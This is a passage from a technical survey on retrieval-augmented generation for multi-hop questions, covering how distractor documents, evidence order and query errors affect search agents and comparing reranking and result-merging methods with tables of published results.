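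Iratni, Boughanem and Dkaki (2025), in *Dynamic Context Selection for Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, gave a model all the evidence for multi-hop questions from MuSiQue and then added distractors. One distractor lowered performance by more than 26% on two-hop questions, 13.5% on three-hop questions and 14.4% on four-hop questions, and a second lowered it further.

Performance fell most on the questions with the fewest hops, possibly in part because one distractor makes up a third of the context for a two-hop question but only a fifth for a four-hop one. That doesn't explain why the losses for three and four hops were almost the same. The main system in the paper answers with Flan-T5-XL, an older model with 3 billion parameters, so the size of these losses may not carry over to current models.

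Luo, Abudukelimu and colleagues (2026), in *MUDDLE*, tested three newer models with whole documents instead of short passages. They used 270 questions about long reports and papers, each answerable from one source document. They kept that source in the context throughout and added two or four other documents. In one version, the added documents shared the source's topic but did not contain the answer. In the other, they were documents chosen as on-topic for different questions, which kept the kinds and lengths of text similar across the two versions. They measured the percentage of questions answered correctly.

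| Model | Source alone | Two unrelated | Two on-topic | Four unrelated | Four on-topic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5-mini | 76.3 | 76.7 | 73.7 | 74.8 | 70.7 |
| gemini-3.5-flash | 73.3 | 72.2 | 71.1 | 71.1 | 72.6 |
| grok-4.3 | 74.4 | 72.6 | 73.3 | 70.7 | 68.2 |

On-topic documents hurt gpt-5-mini more than unrelated ones at both document counts, and the difference was statistically significant when Luo and colleagues pooled the two (p = 0.016). Gemini hardly changed, and with four documents it did slightly better when they were on-topic. Grok lost 3.7 points with four unrelated documents and 6.2 with four on-topic ones, so more than half of its loss did not depend on the topic.

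These effects are small, and each figure comes from a single run. The on-topic sets were also longer, with a median of about 383,000 characters against 362,000 for four documents, which could explain part of the gap.

Newer models probably resist distractors better, but the distractors they were tested on were also milder. Luo and colleagues chose documents for their topic, not for offering a wrong answer, and in the experiments with generated passages, text that was on topic but offered no wrong answer misled models least. The Condor article is a kind of distractor more likely to mislead a model than most of those in *MUDDLE*.

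Several studies from 2024, including *Long-Context LLMs Meet RAG*, found that accuracy rises as a system adds retrieved passages, then levels off and can fall. The difference between harmless and misleading text helps explain this pattern. The first few passages are likely to include the evidence, while each later passage is less likely to add anything new but may still mislead the model. The *MUDDLE* results suggest that accuracy now falls only slightly for some models, at least when the distractors do not state a wrong answer.

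### When the right page is already in the context

In *TAEC*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested Gemini-3.5-Flash as an agent searching pages stored as images. They used ViDoSeek, a set of 1,142 questions that each have one correct page. Each search returned five pages, all of which stayed in the context. When the first search found the correct page, the agent answered 96.0% of questions correctly if it stopped there, but only 39.2% if it made nine or more searches.

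Some of that drop will reflect harder questions, which lead to longer searches. Wu and colleagues also ran a system that retrieves once and then answers. The next table groups all the questions by how many searches the agent made and compares the two systems on the same questions.

| Searches by the agent | Questions | Single retrieval, % correct | Agent, % correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 642 | 86.7 | 93.6 |
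| 2–3 | 197 | 78.7 | 85.3 |
| 4–5 | 84 | 69.0 | 67.9 |
| 6 or more | 219 | 48.4 | 37.9 |

Single retrieval never accumulates pages, but its accuracy also falls by 38 points from the first row to the last, so most of the agent's decline seems to come from harder questions. The accumulated pages may explain the remaining gap of about ten points in the last row. Even that estimate could be too high, because grouping by the agent's own behaviour puts its unlucky runs in the lower rows.

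The harm also varies by model. In a set of questions about slides, on those where each model searched more than once, Gemini-3.5-Flash scored 8.2 points below single retrieval and Kimi-K3 scored 10.2 points above it.

In a controlled test, Wu and colleagues froze the retrieved pages, always kept the correct page in the context, and added only text from unrelated documents. Accuracy fell from 78.8% to 74.8% with 16,000 added tokens and to 73.6% with 32,000. This drop of about five points is a fairly clean measurement of how much irrelevant text lowers a recent model's accuracy when the text offers no competing answer. It is far smaller than the drop across long searches.

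Du and colleagues found much larger losses in small models. On a task that only required adding three variables from a list, about 7,000 tokens of essays lowered Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy by 59% from a baseline of 96%.

In another experiment, Mistral-7B copied out the facts of a maths problem and then solved it from the copy alone. This raised accuracy from 35.5% to 66.7% when the original prompt contained 26,000 tokens of filler. The model could evidently find the facts but had trouble using them in a long context.

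### When evidence is missing

If nothing in the context answers the question, the right move for an agent is to recognise this and search again. Random text makes that easy. Fasolino (2026), in *In RAG We Trust?*, gave Llama 3.1 8B three true but off-topic passages and told it to answer only from them. It abstained in all 147 runs, although it answered 83.7% correctly when it had no passages and could use its memory. (A readiness to abstain has its own cost, since agents also give up on questions they could solve.)

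Text that asserts something false is harder to recognise. Fasolino edited the retrieved passages, for example moving the Eiffel Tower to Madrid, and looked at questions the model had answered correctly from the originals. The model no longer gave the right answer in 35.7% of runs with one of the three passages altered, 54.0% with two altered, and 72.0% with all three altered. In the control runs, where no passage changed, this happened 0.4% of the time.

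In many of these failures the model abstained, and it repeated the false value in at most 23.5% of runs. The edits replaced true statements with false ones, so part of the loss comes from missing evidence. The test set had only 37 different questions, and the 95% interval for three altered passages is about 52% to 92%.

A context that holds only part of the chain can look complete. In *Masking in Multi-hop QA*, Huang, Vougiouklis and colleagues (2025) removed only the first evidence document from MuSiQue questions. On two-hop questions where Qwen2.5-7B could not supply the missing fact itself, its accuracy with step-by-step reasoning fell from 40.3% to 14.8%. After fine-tuning on MuSiQue, the model still answered 36.2% of these questions correctly without the document, down from 63.9% with it. On four-hop questions, the fine-tuned model did no worse without the first document (57.2%) than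 with it (56.2%).

These correct answers are not reassuring, because the model probably reached them by skipping the first hop, the shortcut that MuSiQue was designed to prevent. If Vekoma is the only manufacturer mentioned in the passages, a model that takes this shortcut will answer "the Netherlands".

### Order and position

In *Lost in the Middle* (2023), Liu, Lin and colleagues found that models used information best when it was at the beginning or end of the context and worst when it was in the middle. The effect can be slight when the context is short. When Iratni and colleagues placed the relevant passages at the beginning, middle or end of a list of five, exact match was 54.5%, 53.9% and 55.7% respectively.

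In multi-hop questions, the order of the evidence documents relative to one another may also matter. Most language models use a causal mask, so each token can draw only on the text before it. If the Mack Rides article comes first, the model processes it before anything has connected the company to the ride. Huang and colleagues tested whether this matters using up to 20 documents, including distractors. They put the evidence either in the order of the reasoning or in reverse, and compared both with the dataset's original order.

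Without fine-tuning, no evidence order was consistently best for the eight causal models tested, and accuracy changed by about two points at most. After fine-tuning, every model did better with the evidence in reasoning order (by 1.0 to 3.7 points) and worse with it reversed (by 1.4 to 4.3). When Qwen2.5-7B was fine-tuned with a mask that lets all parts of the context attend to each other, accuracy on the original order rose from 58.1% to 63.0%.

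The distance between evidence documents mattered more for models without fine-tuning. Huang and colleagues kept the evidence in reasoning order and inserted zero to five distractors after each document, always leaving the last evidence document at the end. Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy generally fell as the gaps widened. They also shuffled the documents 20 times for each question and chose the order that produced the highest peak in the model's attention to a single document. This raised accuracy from 28.6% to 33.7%, so the arrangement of the whole context matters even when reversing the evidence does not.

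A search agent finds the evidence in the right order almost automatically, because it has to find the name Mack Rides before it can search for it. It has less control over how far apart the evidence documents are. On BrowseComp-Plus, dozens of irrelevant results may separate two of them. The agent's reasoning probably helps, since writing "Mack Rides made Lost Gravity" repeats the first fact close to the second search. Huang and colleagues used mostly prompts of 4,000 tokens or less and models of up to 14 billion parameters, so it is uncertain how well their results apply to long searches by larger models.

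### How a wrong first hop spreads

In all the experiments so far, the distractor affects only the answer, but in a search loop it can also affect the next query. Suppose the agent reads the Condor article and mistakes Vekoma for the maker of Lost Gravity. It then searches for "Vekoma" and finds several accurate documents that agree with each other but describe the wrong company. A reranker that scores passages against this query will not catch the error, because articles about Vekoma match the query. Vekoma is Dutch, so the location of the park also seems to confirm the answer.

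Studies of failed runs describe similar cases. In an example from *PRO-Step* (2026), an agent pursued the television network NBC when the reasoning chain required CBS, repeated the same fruitless search four times and then made up an answer. In a run from *K-BrowseComp* (2026), a set of web-search questions about Korea, the model combined several clues in one broad query, followed a prominent result about a university song and returned a plausible phrase from the wrong institution.

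Some systems make this error more likely by planning all the sub-questions before they search. *DeFT-RAG* (2026) points out that they must then guess the linking names in advance, and that a wrong guess misdirects every later step. It also reports that methods alternating between search and reasoning retrieve the complete evidence for only 19–41% of three-hop questions. Such figures would be unsurprising even if errors did not carry over from one step to the next. A system that found each document with a probability of 0.74, independently of the others, would find all three 41% of the time.

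Comparing question types gives a better hint. *PRISM* (2025) reports that bridge questions made up 90.4% of the HotpotQA questions for which its system missed some evidence. They make up about 80% of the development set, which labels every question that is not a comparison as a bridge question. If the tested questions had the same mix, a bridge question was about 2.4 times as likely as a comparison question to end with evidence missing. A comparison question usually names both things to look up, so failing to find one need not affect the search for the other. But the second document for a bridge question also tends to share fewer words with the question, which makes it harder to find even when the first hop succeeds.

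*Bridge Evidence* (Mukhopadhyay, Ghosh and Chatterjee, 2026) measured more directly what carries over from one search to the next. The study ran Qwen2.5-7B on 1,000 HotpotQA questions, with up to four searches and ten paragraphs per search, and checked whether the next query named the people, places and other entities in each paragraph. Entities concentrated in the evidence paragraphs appeared in the next query 6.1% of the time, compared with 1.5% for entities found only in irrelevant paragraphs.

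The agent was thus four times as likely to pick up a useful name as a useless one, but there were more than twice as many useless names (145,927 against 68,546). Multiplying the rates by these counts suggests that about a third of the names carried forward from the two groups came only from irrelevant paragraphs. Not all of these are mistakes, because an irrelevant paragraph may mention someone the question also names.

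Mukhopadhyay and colleagues also deleted the paragraphs the agent had read, one at a time, and reran the search from that point. The typical deletion changed nothing. On average, however, deletion raised the F1 score of the final answer by about two points, and the evidence ranked slightly higher in the results of the next query, so the average paragraph did a little harm. Some of this effect could be noise from the reruns, since a model does not always give the same output even with randomness switched off.

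None of these studies inserts a misleading passage into the first results and tracks the search that follows, so they do not show how often a single distractor leads an agent to search for the wrong thing. There is good evidence that many searches go wrong because of their queries. Liu and Zhu found that their agents missed evidence mainly because of the agents' queries, not because of the retriever's limits.

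An agent can still recover if it searches for something different. *Strategic Navigation or Stochastic Search?* (2026) measured how much agents changed their queries after a failed search over a document collection. The more successful agents tried a substantially different query, while the less successful ones tended to rephrase the old one. An agent stuck on Vekoma, for example, would go back to searching for the name of the ride.

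## How rerankers order evidence, and why multi-hop questions are hard for them

A search for the manufacturer of Lost Gravity may match dozens of articles on rides and parks, but the agent reads only the top few. A reranker can improve that selection by reordering the retriever's candidates.

A reranker cannot add anything the retriever missed. Sharifymoghaddam and Lin tested this on BrowseComp-Plus by searching once with the whole question. The retriever's top five results held 14.9% of the evidence documents, and its top ten held 20.8%. Reranking the top ten could therefore raise the recall of the top five to 20.8% at most, and the best reranker reached 19.7%. With 50 candidates to choose from, it reached 32.2%.

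### Pointwise, listwise and reasoning rerankers

A *pointwise* reranker scores each candidate alone. Its input is the query and one passage, and its output is one number. monoT5, an older model that still serves as a common baseline, learned to output "true" for a relevant passage and "false" for an irrelevant one. The score is the probability of "true":

$$s(q,p) = \frac{e^{z_{\text{true}}}}{e^{z_{\text{true}}} + e^{z_{\text{false}}}}$$

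Here $z_{\text{true}}$ and $z_{\text{false}}$ are the raw scores the model assigns to the two words. The newer Qwen3-Reranker does the same with "yes" and "no". Scoring 50 candidates takes 50 short calls, which can all run at once. Researchers call these models *cross-encoders* because they process the query and the passage together.

A *listwise* reranker takes the query and a numbered list of passages, and outputs an ordering such as "[3] > [1] > [2]". Long lists may not fit in one prompt, so Sharifymoghaddam and Lin used a window of 20 documents that moves up the list ten places at a time. For 50 candidates, it works like this:

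1. Reorder the documents at positions 31–50.
2. Reorder positions 21–40, which now include the ten best from the first window.
3. Reorder positions 11–30.
4. Reorder positions 1–20, and pass the top five to the agent.

A document that starts in 50th place can reach the top if it finishes among the best ten in each of the first three windows. The model reads 4 × 20 = 80 documents to rank 50, or each document 1.6 times on average. At 512 tokens per document, that is about 41,000 tokens, compared with about 26,000 for a pointwise reranker. The four calls also have to run one after another. (A third type, the *pairwise* reranker, compares two passages at a time. Comparing every pair among 50 candidates would take 1,225 calls.)

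A *reasoning* reranker writes out its reasoning before it scores a passage. Rank1, for example, takes one query and one passage, as a pointwise reranker does, but writes an explanation before answering "true" or "false". This is slow because the model generates the explanation one token at a time. In *DualView*, Zhang, Li and Zhao (2026) put the delay from such rerankers at 200–400 milliseconds. They measured about 22 milliseconds for conventional cross-encoders with around 560 million parameters, though on no more than ten candidates per question.

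### How the second hop gets buried

Suppose the retriever has found the articles on Lost Gravity, Walibi Holland, Condor and Mack Rides, and a pointwise reranker scores each against "In what country was Lost Gravity manufactured?" The Lost Gravity article should come first. The Condor article also looks like a good match, but nothing in the question points to Mack Rides. The Lost Gravity article says that Mack Rides made the ride, but that article is not in the reranker's input when it scores the Mack Rides article. Unless the model learned in training who made the ride, it will probably rank the gold Mack Rides article below the Condor distractor.

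*DetouR* (Chen, Shi et al., 2026) measured how often this happens. One of its example questions asks where Nancy Lincoln's husband was buried, which requires the page on Thomas Lincoln, whom the question does not name. In the paper's test, Qwen3-Reranker-8B chose ten passages from about 28 that an agent had retrieved. It kept 81.2% of the evidence pages that the question did not name on 2WikiMultiHopQA, and 97.8% on HotpotQA. Crowd workers wrote HotpotQA's questions, which may describe the unnamed page in more detail. That would give the reranker more to match.

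Reranking with a weaker model can make retrieval worse. In *Per-Query Gating of LLM Rerankers for Multi-Hop Retrieval*, Bacellar (2026) measured how often the passage for the final hop was among the top five results on 2WikiMultiHopQA. Without reranking, it was in the top five for 62.3% of questions. A cross-encoder, BGE-reranker-large, lowered this to 59.5%, while Llama-3.3-70B, which scored all the candidates in one prompt, raised it to 80.0%.

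*Modeling Contextual Passage Utility for Multihop Question Answering* (Jain and Garimella, 2025) reports a larger failure for monoT5. On HotpotQA, its top two passages held 40.9% of the evidence, compared with 52.3% for BM25, although monoT5 beat BM25 by about 13 points on MuSiQue and 10 on 2WikiMultiHopQA. The HotpotQA result is hard to trust, because monoT5 ranked an evidence passage first for only 41% of questions. In the *DualView* tests, a small cross-encoder with 22 million parameters must have ranked one first for at least 90%, judging by its average rank score.

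### The question, the current query or both

Search agents can avoid much of this problem by reranking results against the current query, as Sharifymoghaddam and Lin's agents did. Once the agent has read that Mack Rides made the ride and searches for "Mack Rides", the second hop is an ordinary one-hop search. Sharifymoghaddam and Lin also argue that agents' queries are simpler than the original questions, which is partly why they set their rerankers to a low reasoning level. Evidence therefore gets buried mostly in systems that search only once or that choose their final passages by scoring them against the original question.

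The current query also has weaknesses. It includes any mistake the agent has made, such as taking Vekoma for the manufacturer. A bare query also omits what the agent wants to know, so the reranker might place a list of Mack Rides coasters above a page that gives the company's location. Adding the original question would restore the word "country", but the reranker would then also favour articles on Lost Gravity, which the agent has already read.

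*RE3RANK* (Yan, Murawaki and colleagues, 2026) comes close to testing the combination, though without a search agent. Its reranker first writes a reasoning trace about the question and 50 candidates. A second copy of the model then scores each candidate by how much attention it receives from the trace, using two attention heads (components that control which parts of the text the model draws on). A trace can restate the question and name Mack Rides, so it works somewhat like a query containing both.

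Yan and colleagues measured what share of the relevant passages among the candidates reached the top three, averaged over nine test sets. This share fell by 3.1 to 4.5 points, depending on model size, when they scored with the question alone instead of the trace. The drop overstates the benefit of the trace, because the models had been trained with traces. A separate 4-billion-parameter version trained to score with the question alone did 2.7 points worse than the version with traces. The version with traces was also slower than QRRanker, a reranker of the same size that uses only the question, taking 0.81 seconds per query compared with 0.28.

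### Scoring passages together

If the reranker reads the Lost Gravity and Mack Rides articles together, it can find the link between them. The *RE3RANK* results suggest that this helps. The next table shows the percentage of relevant passages in the top three. Every reranker ranked the same 50 candidates.

| Reranker | Type | HotpotQA | 2WikiMultiHopQA | MuSiQue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 83.1 | 86.1 | 64.6 |
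| Qwen3-Reranker, 0.6B | Pointwise | 86.5 | 84.8 | 66.0 |
| Qwen3-Reranker, 8B | Pointwise | 91.9 | 88.3 | 69.4 |
| jina-reranker-v3.5, 0.6B | Listwise | 96.0 | 94.5 | 76.0 |
| ReasonRank, 32B | Listwise, with reasoning | 94.8 | 96.4 | 68.6 |
| RE3RANK, 4B | Listwise, with reasoning | 97.6 | 99.1 | 84.4 |

The small listwise model beat the pointwise model of the same size by nine to ten points on every set, and it also beat the much larger pointwise model. But the models differ in their training as well as their input. For example, RE3RANK was trained on other questions from MuSiQue, the set where its lead is largest.

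Jain and Garimella ran a cleaner comparison by training the same Llama models on the same labels, once to score passages singly and once to score them all in one prompt. Scoring the passages together helped only slightly on HotpotQA and 2WikiMultiHopQA, which have 10 passages per question, and did clearly worse on MuSiQue, which has 20. They suspect that the models overlooked passages in the middle of the longer prompt. So a listwise prompt makes the link between passages available, but a model may need suitable training to use it.

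Jain and Garimella's main proposal is to score how useful a passage $p_i$ is given the question $q$ and the earlier passages $P_{<i}$, written as $U(p_i \mid P_{<i}, q)$. To make training data, they had OpenAI's o1 answer each question and cite the passages it used at each step. GPT-4o then rated every passage from 1 to 5 according to its role in that reasoning. In the Lost Gravity example, the Mack Rides article would get a high rating because the last step depends on it.

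They then trained a small model, RoBERTa-large, to predict the ratings. Its top five passages contained 98.3% of the evidence on HotpotQA, 73.2% on MuSiQue and 99.0% on 2WikiMultiHopQA. GPT-4o, which scored passages for relevance without training on the task, reached 86.1%, 50.1% and 75.1%, respectively.

Despite the formula, the trained model receives only the question and one passage, so it cannot use the Lost Gravity article to identify Mack Rides as relevant. It may instead have learned that questions about where something was made usually need an article on a company, which would also favour an article on Vekoma. The training examples came from the same three datasets as the test, so some of the model's lead over GPT-4o probably comes from having learned how those datasets choose their distractors.

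Lee, Jo and colleagues (2025), in *Shifting from Ranking to Set Selection for Retrieval Augmented Generation*, drop the ranking altogether. Their model, SETR, reads the question with 20 retrieved passages and follows three steps:

1. List the facts needed to answer the question.
2. Find the passages that supply each fact.
3. Choose a set of passages that covers the facts, of whatever size is needed.

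For the Lost Gravity question, the needs would be to identify the ride's manufacturer and that company's country. The Mack Rides article meets the second need, even though it bears little resemblance to the question. Lee and colleagues had GPT-4o select evidence this way for 40,000 questions, then trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model to imitate its selections.

The rerankers compared with SETR always passed on five passages. The scores measure exact match, except on MultiHopRAG, a set of questions about news articles, where they measure accuracy.

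| Method | Passages | HotpotQA | 2WikiMultiHopQA | MuSiQue | MultiHopRAG |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No reranking | 5 | 30.1 | 31.2 | 7.4 | 41.8 |
| GPT-4o, listwise | 5 | 33.9 | 34.4 | 9.4 | 45.7 |
| SETR, selection only | 3.4 | 36.7 | 34.8 | 10.4 | 46.2 |
| SETR, all three steps | 2.9 | 36.6 | 35.4 | 10.8 | 47.1 |

The selection-only version of SETR, which outputs its choice of passages without listing any needs, provides most of the gain. Listing the needs adds less than a point on each dataset. On MultiHopRAG, the full version's passages contained about as much of the evidence as GPT-4o's top five (36.7% against 36.0%), with fewer irrelevant passages among them. Some of SETR's advantage may therefore come from showing the model less text. A reranker that passed on only its top three passages would be a fairer comparison.

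DualView gives each passage two scores. A local score compares the passage with the question, and a global score comes from a small network that processes all the candidates together. A gate $g_i$ between 0 and 1 sets the balance for each passage:

$$s_i = g_i \, s_i^{\text{local}} + (1 - g_i) \, s_i^{\text{global}}$$

Suppose the Mack Rides article has a local score of 0.2 and a global score of 0.9, the Condor article has 0.7 and 0.3, and the gate is 0.3 for both. Mack Rides then gets 0.06 + 0.63 = 0.69 and Condor gets 0.21 + 0.21 = 0.42. Condor would rank higher on the local score alone.

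On MuSiQue, DualView put all the evidence in its top four for 97.8% of questions, compared with 78.1% for the best large cross-encoder. Without the global score, DualView fell to 87.1%. The test was too easy for these results to show that scoring passages together helps. Each question had only six candidates, and Zhang and colleagues took the added distractors from 2WikiMultiHopQA, so a model could do well by learning to tell the two datasets apart. A tiny baseline that scored passages one at a time reached 94.7%. On HotpotQA, with its own distractors, DualView reached 82.5% and the best cross-encoder 92.8%. DualView's speed is a clearer advantage, at 4 milliseconds per question if the system has already converted the documents to vectors.

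Another approach ranks whole paths instead of single passages. PromptRank, for instance, places a sequence of documents in a prompt and measures how likely a language model is to produce the question from it. The pair of articles on Lost Gravity and Mack Rides should make the question more likely than the pair on Condor and Vekoma. The number of paths makes this approach difficult, since 20 candidates form 380 ordered pairs and 6,840 ordered triples. On all three datasets in Jain and Garimella's comparison, PromptRank's top five contained less of the evidence than GPT-4o's.

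### Where reranking finds the last hop

The final-hop passage is the most likely to be ranked low, so Bacellar measured it separately. *LastHop@K* is the share of questions whose final-hop passage is in the top $K$ results. Two retrievers supplied up to ten passages each, and Llama-3.3-70B scored every passage from 0 to 10 in a single call. The next table shows LastHop@K, in percent, for the first retriever alone and then after reranking, on about 500 questions per dataset.

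| Dataset | K = 1 | K = 5 | K = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2WikiMultiHopQA | 13.9 → 48.7 | 62.3 → 80.0 | 70.7 → 80.2 |
| MuSiQue | 18.7 → 29.6 | 68.7 → 72.8 | 78.2 → 80.7 |
| HotpotQA | 34.0 → 55.5 | 94.8 → 94.8 | 97.1 → 97.5 |

Reranking raised coverage by 2.5 to 34.8 points in seven of the nine cases. The other two, HotpotQA at $K = 5$ and $K = 10$, were ties because the retriever had already found almost every last-hop passage.

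The largest gains are at $K = 1$, but they matter least for answering multi-hop questions. A reranker that puts the Lost Gravity article first and the Mack Rides article second has ordered the evidence correctly, yet it scores zero at $K = 1$. At $K = 10$, the first retriever's whole list counts, so reordering it cannot change the result, and the gains must come from passages that the second retriever added. The $K = 5$ column is the best evidence that ordering matters. On 2WikiMultiHopQA, Bacellar tried eight ways of combining the two retrievers' scores without a language model, and none scored above 62.3%.

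Reranking made no difference to many questions, so Bacellar trained a gate to predict when to skip it. The gate uses features available before reranking, such as the gap between the top two retrieval scores and the overlap between the two lists. When the gate skips reranking, the system uses either the first retriever's order or an imitation of the language model's scores that takes little compute.

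On questions held out from training, the gate skipped 51% of calls and lowered coverage by 1.2 points on average. It lost the last-hop passage in 190 cases where reranking would have found it, and kept it in 136 where reranking would have lost it. The two HotpotQA ties, where the gate skipped nearly every call, improve the average considerably. In the other seven settings, the gate skipped about 38% of calls and lost 1.5 points. A gate that skipped calls at random did much worse where reranking mattered most, losing 11.1 points on 2WikiMultiHopQA at $K = 1$, compared with 2.4 for the trained gate.

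An earlier version of the paper claimed savings of 73% with no loss. Bacellar withdrew the claim because in some cases the rule for skipped calls had relied on knowing the correct passage. The gate would also save little money, about 13 cents per thousand queries, because reranking them cost only $0.22 to $0.29. The time saved may matter more, but Bacellar assumed a delay of about one second per call rather than measuring it.

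### Merging the results of several searches

Some systems collect results over several searches and then pass a fixed number of passages to a separate model, the *reader*, which writes the answer. They need a rule for merging the lists. A common one is *reciprocal rank fusion*, which adds up a score for each list that contains the passage:

$$\text{RRF}(p) = \sum_{i \,:\, p \in L_i} \frac{1}{c + r_i(p)}$$

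Here $r_i(p)$ is the rank of passage $p$ in list $L_i$, and $c$ is a constant, which Chen and colleagues set to 59 in the DetouR experiments. *Round-robin* merging takes the first result from each list, then the second from each, and skips duplicates.

Suppose an agent makes three searches, and the reader has room for three passages.

| Rank | "Lost Gravity roller coaster manufacturer" | "Lost Gravity coaster manufacturer" | "Mack Rides" |
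|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Lost Gravity | Lost Gravity | Mack Rides |
| 2 | Walibi Holland | Condor | Europa-Park |
| 3 | Condor | Walibi Holland | Lost Gravity |

Under reciprocal rank fusion, Lost Gravity scores 1/60 + 1/60 + 1/62 = 0.049. Walibi Holland and Condor each score 1/61 + 1/62 = 0.033. Mack Rides scores 1/60 = 0.017, so the reader does not receive it. Round-robin merging selects Lost Gravity, Mack Rides and Walibi Holland.

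Because of the constant, appearing in several lists raises a passage's score far more than ranking high in one. With ten results per search, a passage that comes last in two lists scores 2/69 = 0.029, which beats a passage that comes first in only one. This makes sense when the lists are for the same query, because agreement between them is a sign of relevance. In a multi-hop search, each list may be for a different hop, and the second-hop passage often appears in only one list.

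Chen and colleagues tested both rules with four search agents on 1,500 questions from each of two datasets. Each agent ran up to six searches, each returning ten results, and the reader received ten passages. In 18.6% of 2WikiMultiHopQA questions and 13.9% of HotpotQA questions, reciprocal rank fusion dropped an evidence ("gold") passage that round-robin merging kept.

More searching could leave the reader with less of the evidence. When reciprocal rank fusion was used to merge the IRCoT agent's search results on 2WikiMultiHopQA, the share of questions for which the reader received all the evidence peaked after two or three searches, then fell by 10.9 points. With round-robin merging, that share kept rising.

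Repeated queries explain almost all of the fall. Chen and colleagues count a query as a near-repeat if it shares at least 80% of its content words with an earlier one, as the second query in the example does with the first (four of five words). Near-repeats made up about a quarter of follow-up searches and found almost no new evidence. When they left the results of near-repeats out of the merge, the fall shrank from 10.9 points to 0.3. The problem may be smaller in ordinary use, because Chen and colleagues made IRCoT search six times on every question. Under its original stopping rule, the same model answered straight after the first search on 80.5% of these questions.

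DetouR replaces the merging rule with one that follows links. It starts from the retrieved pages that the question names, such as Lost Gravity, and runs personalised PageRank. This scores each page by how often a random walk from the starting pages reaches it, so a link from the Lost Gravity article would raise the score of the Mack Rides article. DetouR also replaces each near-repeat query with a search for a page that the retrieved results link to. The next table shows how often the reader received all the evidence, averaged over the four agents.

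| Method | 2WikiMultiHopQA, % | HotpotQA, % |
|---|---|---|
| Reciprocal rank fusion | 50.5 | 52.0 |
| Round-robin | 59.3 | 60.2 |
| Qwen3-Reranker-8B | 57.9 | 68.1 |
| Link-based selection | 64.5 | 67.9 |
| Link-based selection with random links | 63.4 | 65.9 |
| Full DetouR, with replaced queries | 70.4 | 70.4 |

The 8-billion-parameter reranker, which scored each passage against the original question, did slightly worse than round-robin merging on 2WikiMultiHopQA. Link-based selection, which makes no model calls, beat the reranker on that dataset and tied with it on HotpotQA.

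The links seem to matter less than Chen and colleagues suggest, at least for keeping evidence. When they rewired the links at random, selection kept most of its lead over round-robin merging. Correct links mattered more for the answers on 2WikiMultiHopQA, where random links lowered exact match by 1.3 points.

Replacing the near-repeat queries added another 5.9 points on 2WikiMultiHopQA and 2.5 on HotpotQA. On HotpotQA, 53–73% of the evidence pages that an agent never retrieved had a link from one of its top three results.

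These experiments used BM25, which leaves more for DetouR to fix than a dense retriever does. When Search-R1 used the dense retriever it was trained with, only 12% of its searches were near-repeats. With round-robin merging, the reader already received all the evidence for 83% of 2WikiMultiHopQA questions. DetouR raised this to 86% but did not improve exact match. On the live web, where search results rarely link to one another, DetouR raised exact match by 1.3 points on 2WikiMultiHopQA and 0.2 on HotpotQA. With 200 questions each, these gains are too small to distinguish from chance.

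## What reranking does to the answers of search agents

Reranking gives agents more of the evidence, and on BrowseComp-Plus it leads to many more correct answers. Two studies from 2026 tested 62 setups with a reranker on that test set. Every setup scored higher than the same agent and retriever without reranking.

### Reordering each batch of results

Sharifymoghaddam and Lin used gpt-oss-20b and the larger gpt-oss-120b as agents, each at low, medium and high reasoning effort. For every query, the dense retriever Qwen3-Embedding-8B fetched the top $d$ documents, and another copy of the agent's model reordered them as a list. The agent received the best five, each cut to 512 tokens. At $d = 0$, it received the retriever's top five. The next table shows accuracy (in percent) at each depth and the number of searches per question.

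| Agent | Effort | d = 0 | d = 10 | d = 20 | d = 50 | Searches, d = 0 | Searches, d = 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b | Low | 17.3 | 19.6 | 23.0 | 25.7 | 2.1 | 2.1 |
| gpt-oss-20b | Medium | 35.6 | 39.0 | 43.4 | 49.1 | 13.8 | 12.7 |
| gpt-oss-20b | High | 41.4 | 48.3 | 52.7 | 56.0 | 29.8 | 27.1 |
| gpt-oss-120b | Low | 28.2 | 31.8 | 36.9 | 42.7 | 2.5 | 2.4 |
| gpt-oss-120b | Medium | 40.4 | 48.7 | 54.0 | 58.0 | 11.2 | 10.2 |
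| gpt-oss-120b | High | 51.2 | 54.7 | 59.0 | 63.4 | 26.4 | 23.1 |

Reranking 50 candidates raised accuracy by 8 to 18 points. Recall also rose, for example from 56.2% to 71.3% for gpt-oss-20b at high reasoning effort, but the extra evidence may not explain the whole gain in accuracy.

The agent receives five results per search at every depth. Reranking therefore changes which results each search returns but not how many, so these experiments do not test whether a shorter context helps. The small drop in searches does shorten the context a little, by at most about 7,000 of 76,000 tokens for gpt-oss-20b at high effort.

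Sharifymoghaddam and Lin ran each setup once. When they repeated the setup with gpt-oss-120b at medium effort and $d = 20$ five times, accuracy averaged 52.3%, with a 95% interval of about 1.5 points either way. The run in the table scored 54.0%. A difference of a point or two between setups may therefore be chance, but the gains at $d = 50$ are much larger.

The number of candidates reranked mattered more than the size of the reranker. In a test with a single search on the whole question, gpt-oss-20b at low effort placed 25.4% of the evidence in the top five when given 50 candidates, compared with 25.1% for gpt-oss-120b at medium effort when given 20.

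### Reranking or more reasoning

Letting an agent reason for longer can also improve its answers. Without reranking, raising gpt-oss-20b's reasoning effort from medium to high increased its score from 35.6% to 41.4% and more than doubled the number of searches it made. Reranking 20 candidates at medium effort increased the score from 35.6% to 43.4%.

To compare the costs, Sharifymoghaddam and Lin define the *effective token cost*:

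$$\text{ETC} = I_{\text{new}} + \alpha \, I_{\text{cached}} + \beta \, O$$

Here $I_{\text{cached}}$ is input the system processed at an earlier step and can reuse, $I_{\text{new}}$ is the rest of the input, and $O$ is everything the model generates, including its reasoning. Reused input is cheaper, so $\alpha$ lies between 0.1 and 0.5. Generating output is slower and more expensive than processing input, so $\beta$ lies between 3 and 7.

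Most of an agent's input is its own earlier context, which the system can reuse from a cache, while most of a reranker's input is new candidates. For gpt-oss-20b at high effort with $d = 50$, the reranker processed about a million input tokens per question, and only 5% of them came from the cache. The agent processed more than twice as many, but 97% of them were cached.

Applying the formula to the published token counts, with the middle values $\alpha = 0.3$ and $\beta = 5$, gives these costs per question:

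| Agent | Effort | Depth | Accuracy, % | Effective tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b | Medium | 0 | 35.6 | 150,000 |
| gpt-oss-20b | Medium | 20 | 43.4 | 330,000 |
| gpt-oss-20b | Medium | 50 | 49.1 | 870,000 |
| gpt-oss-20b | High | 0 | 41.4 | 650,000 |
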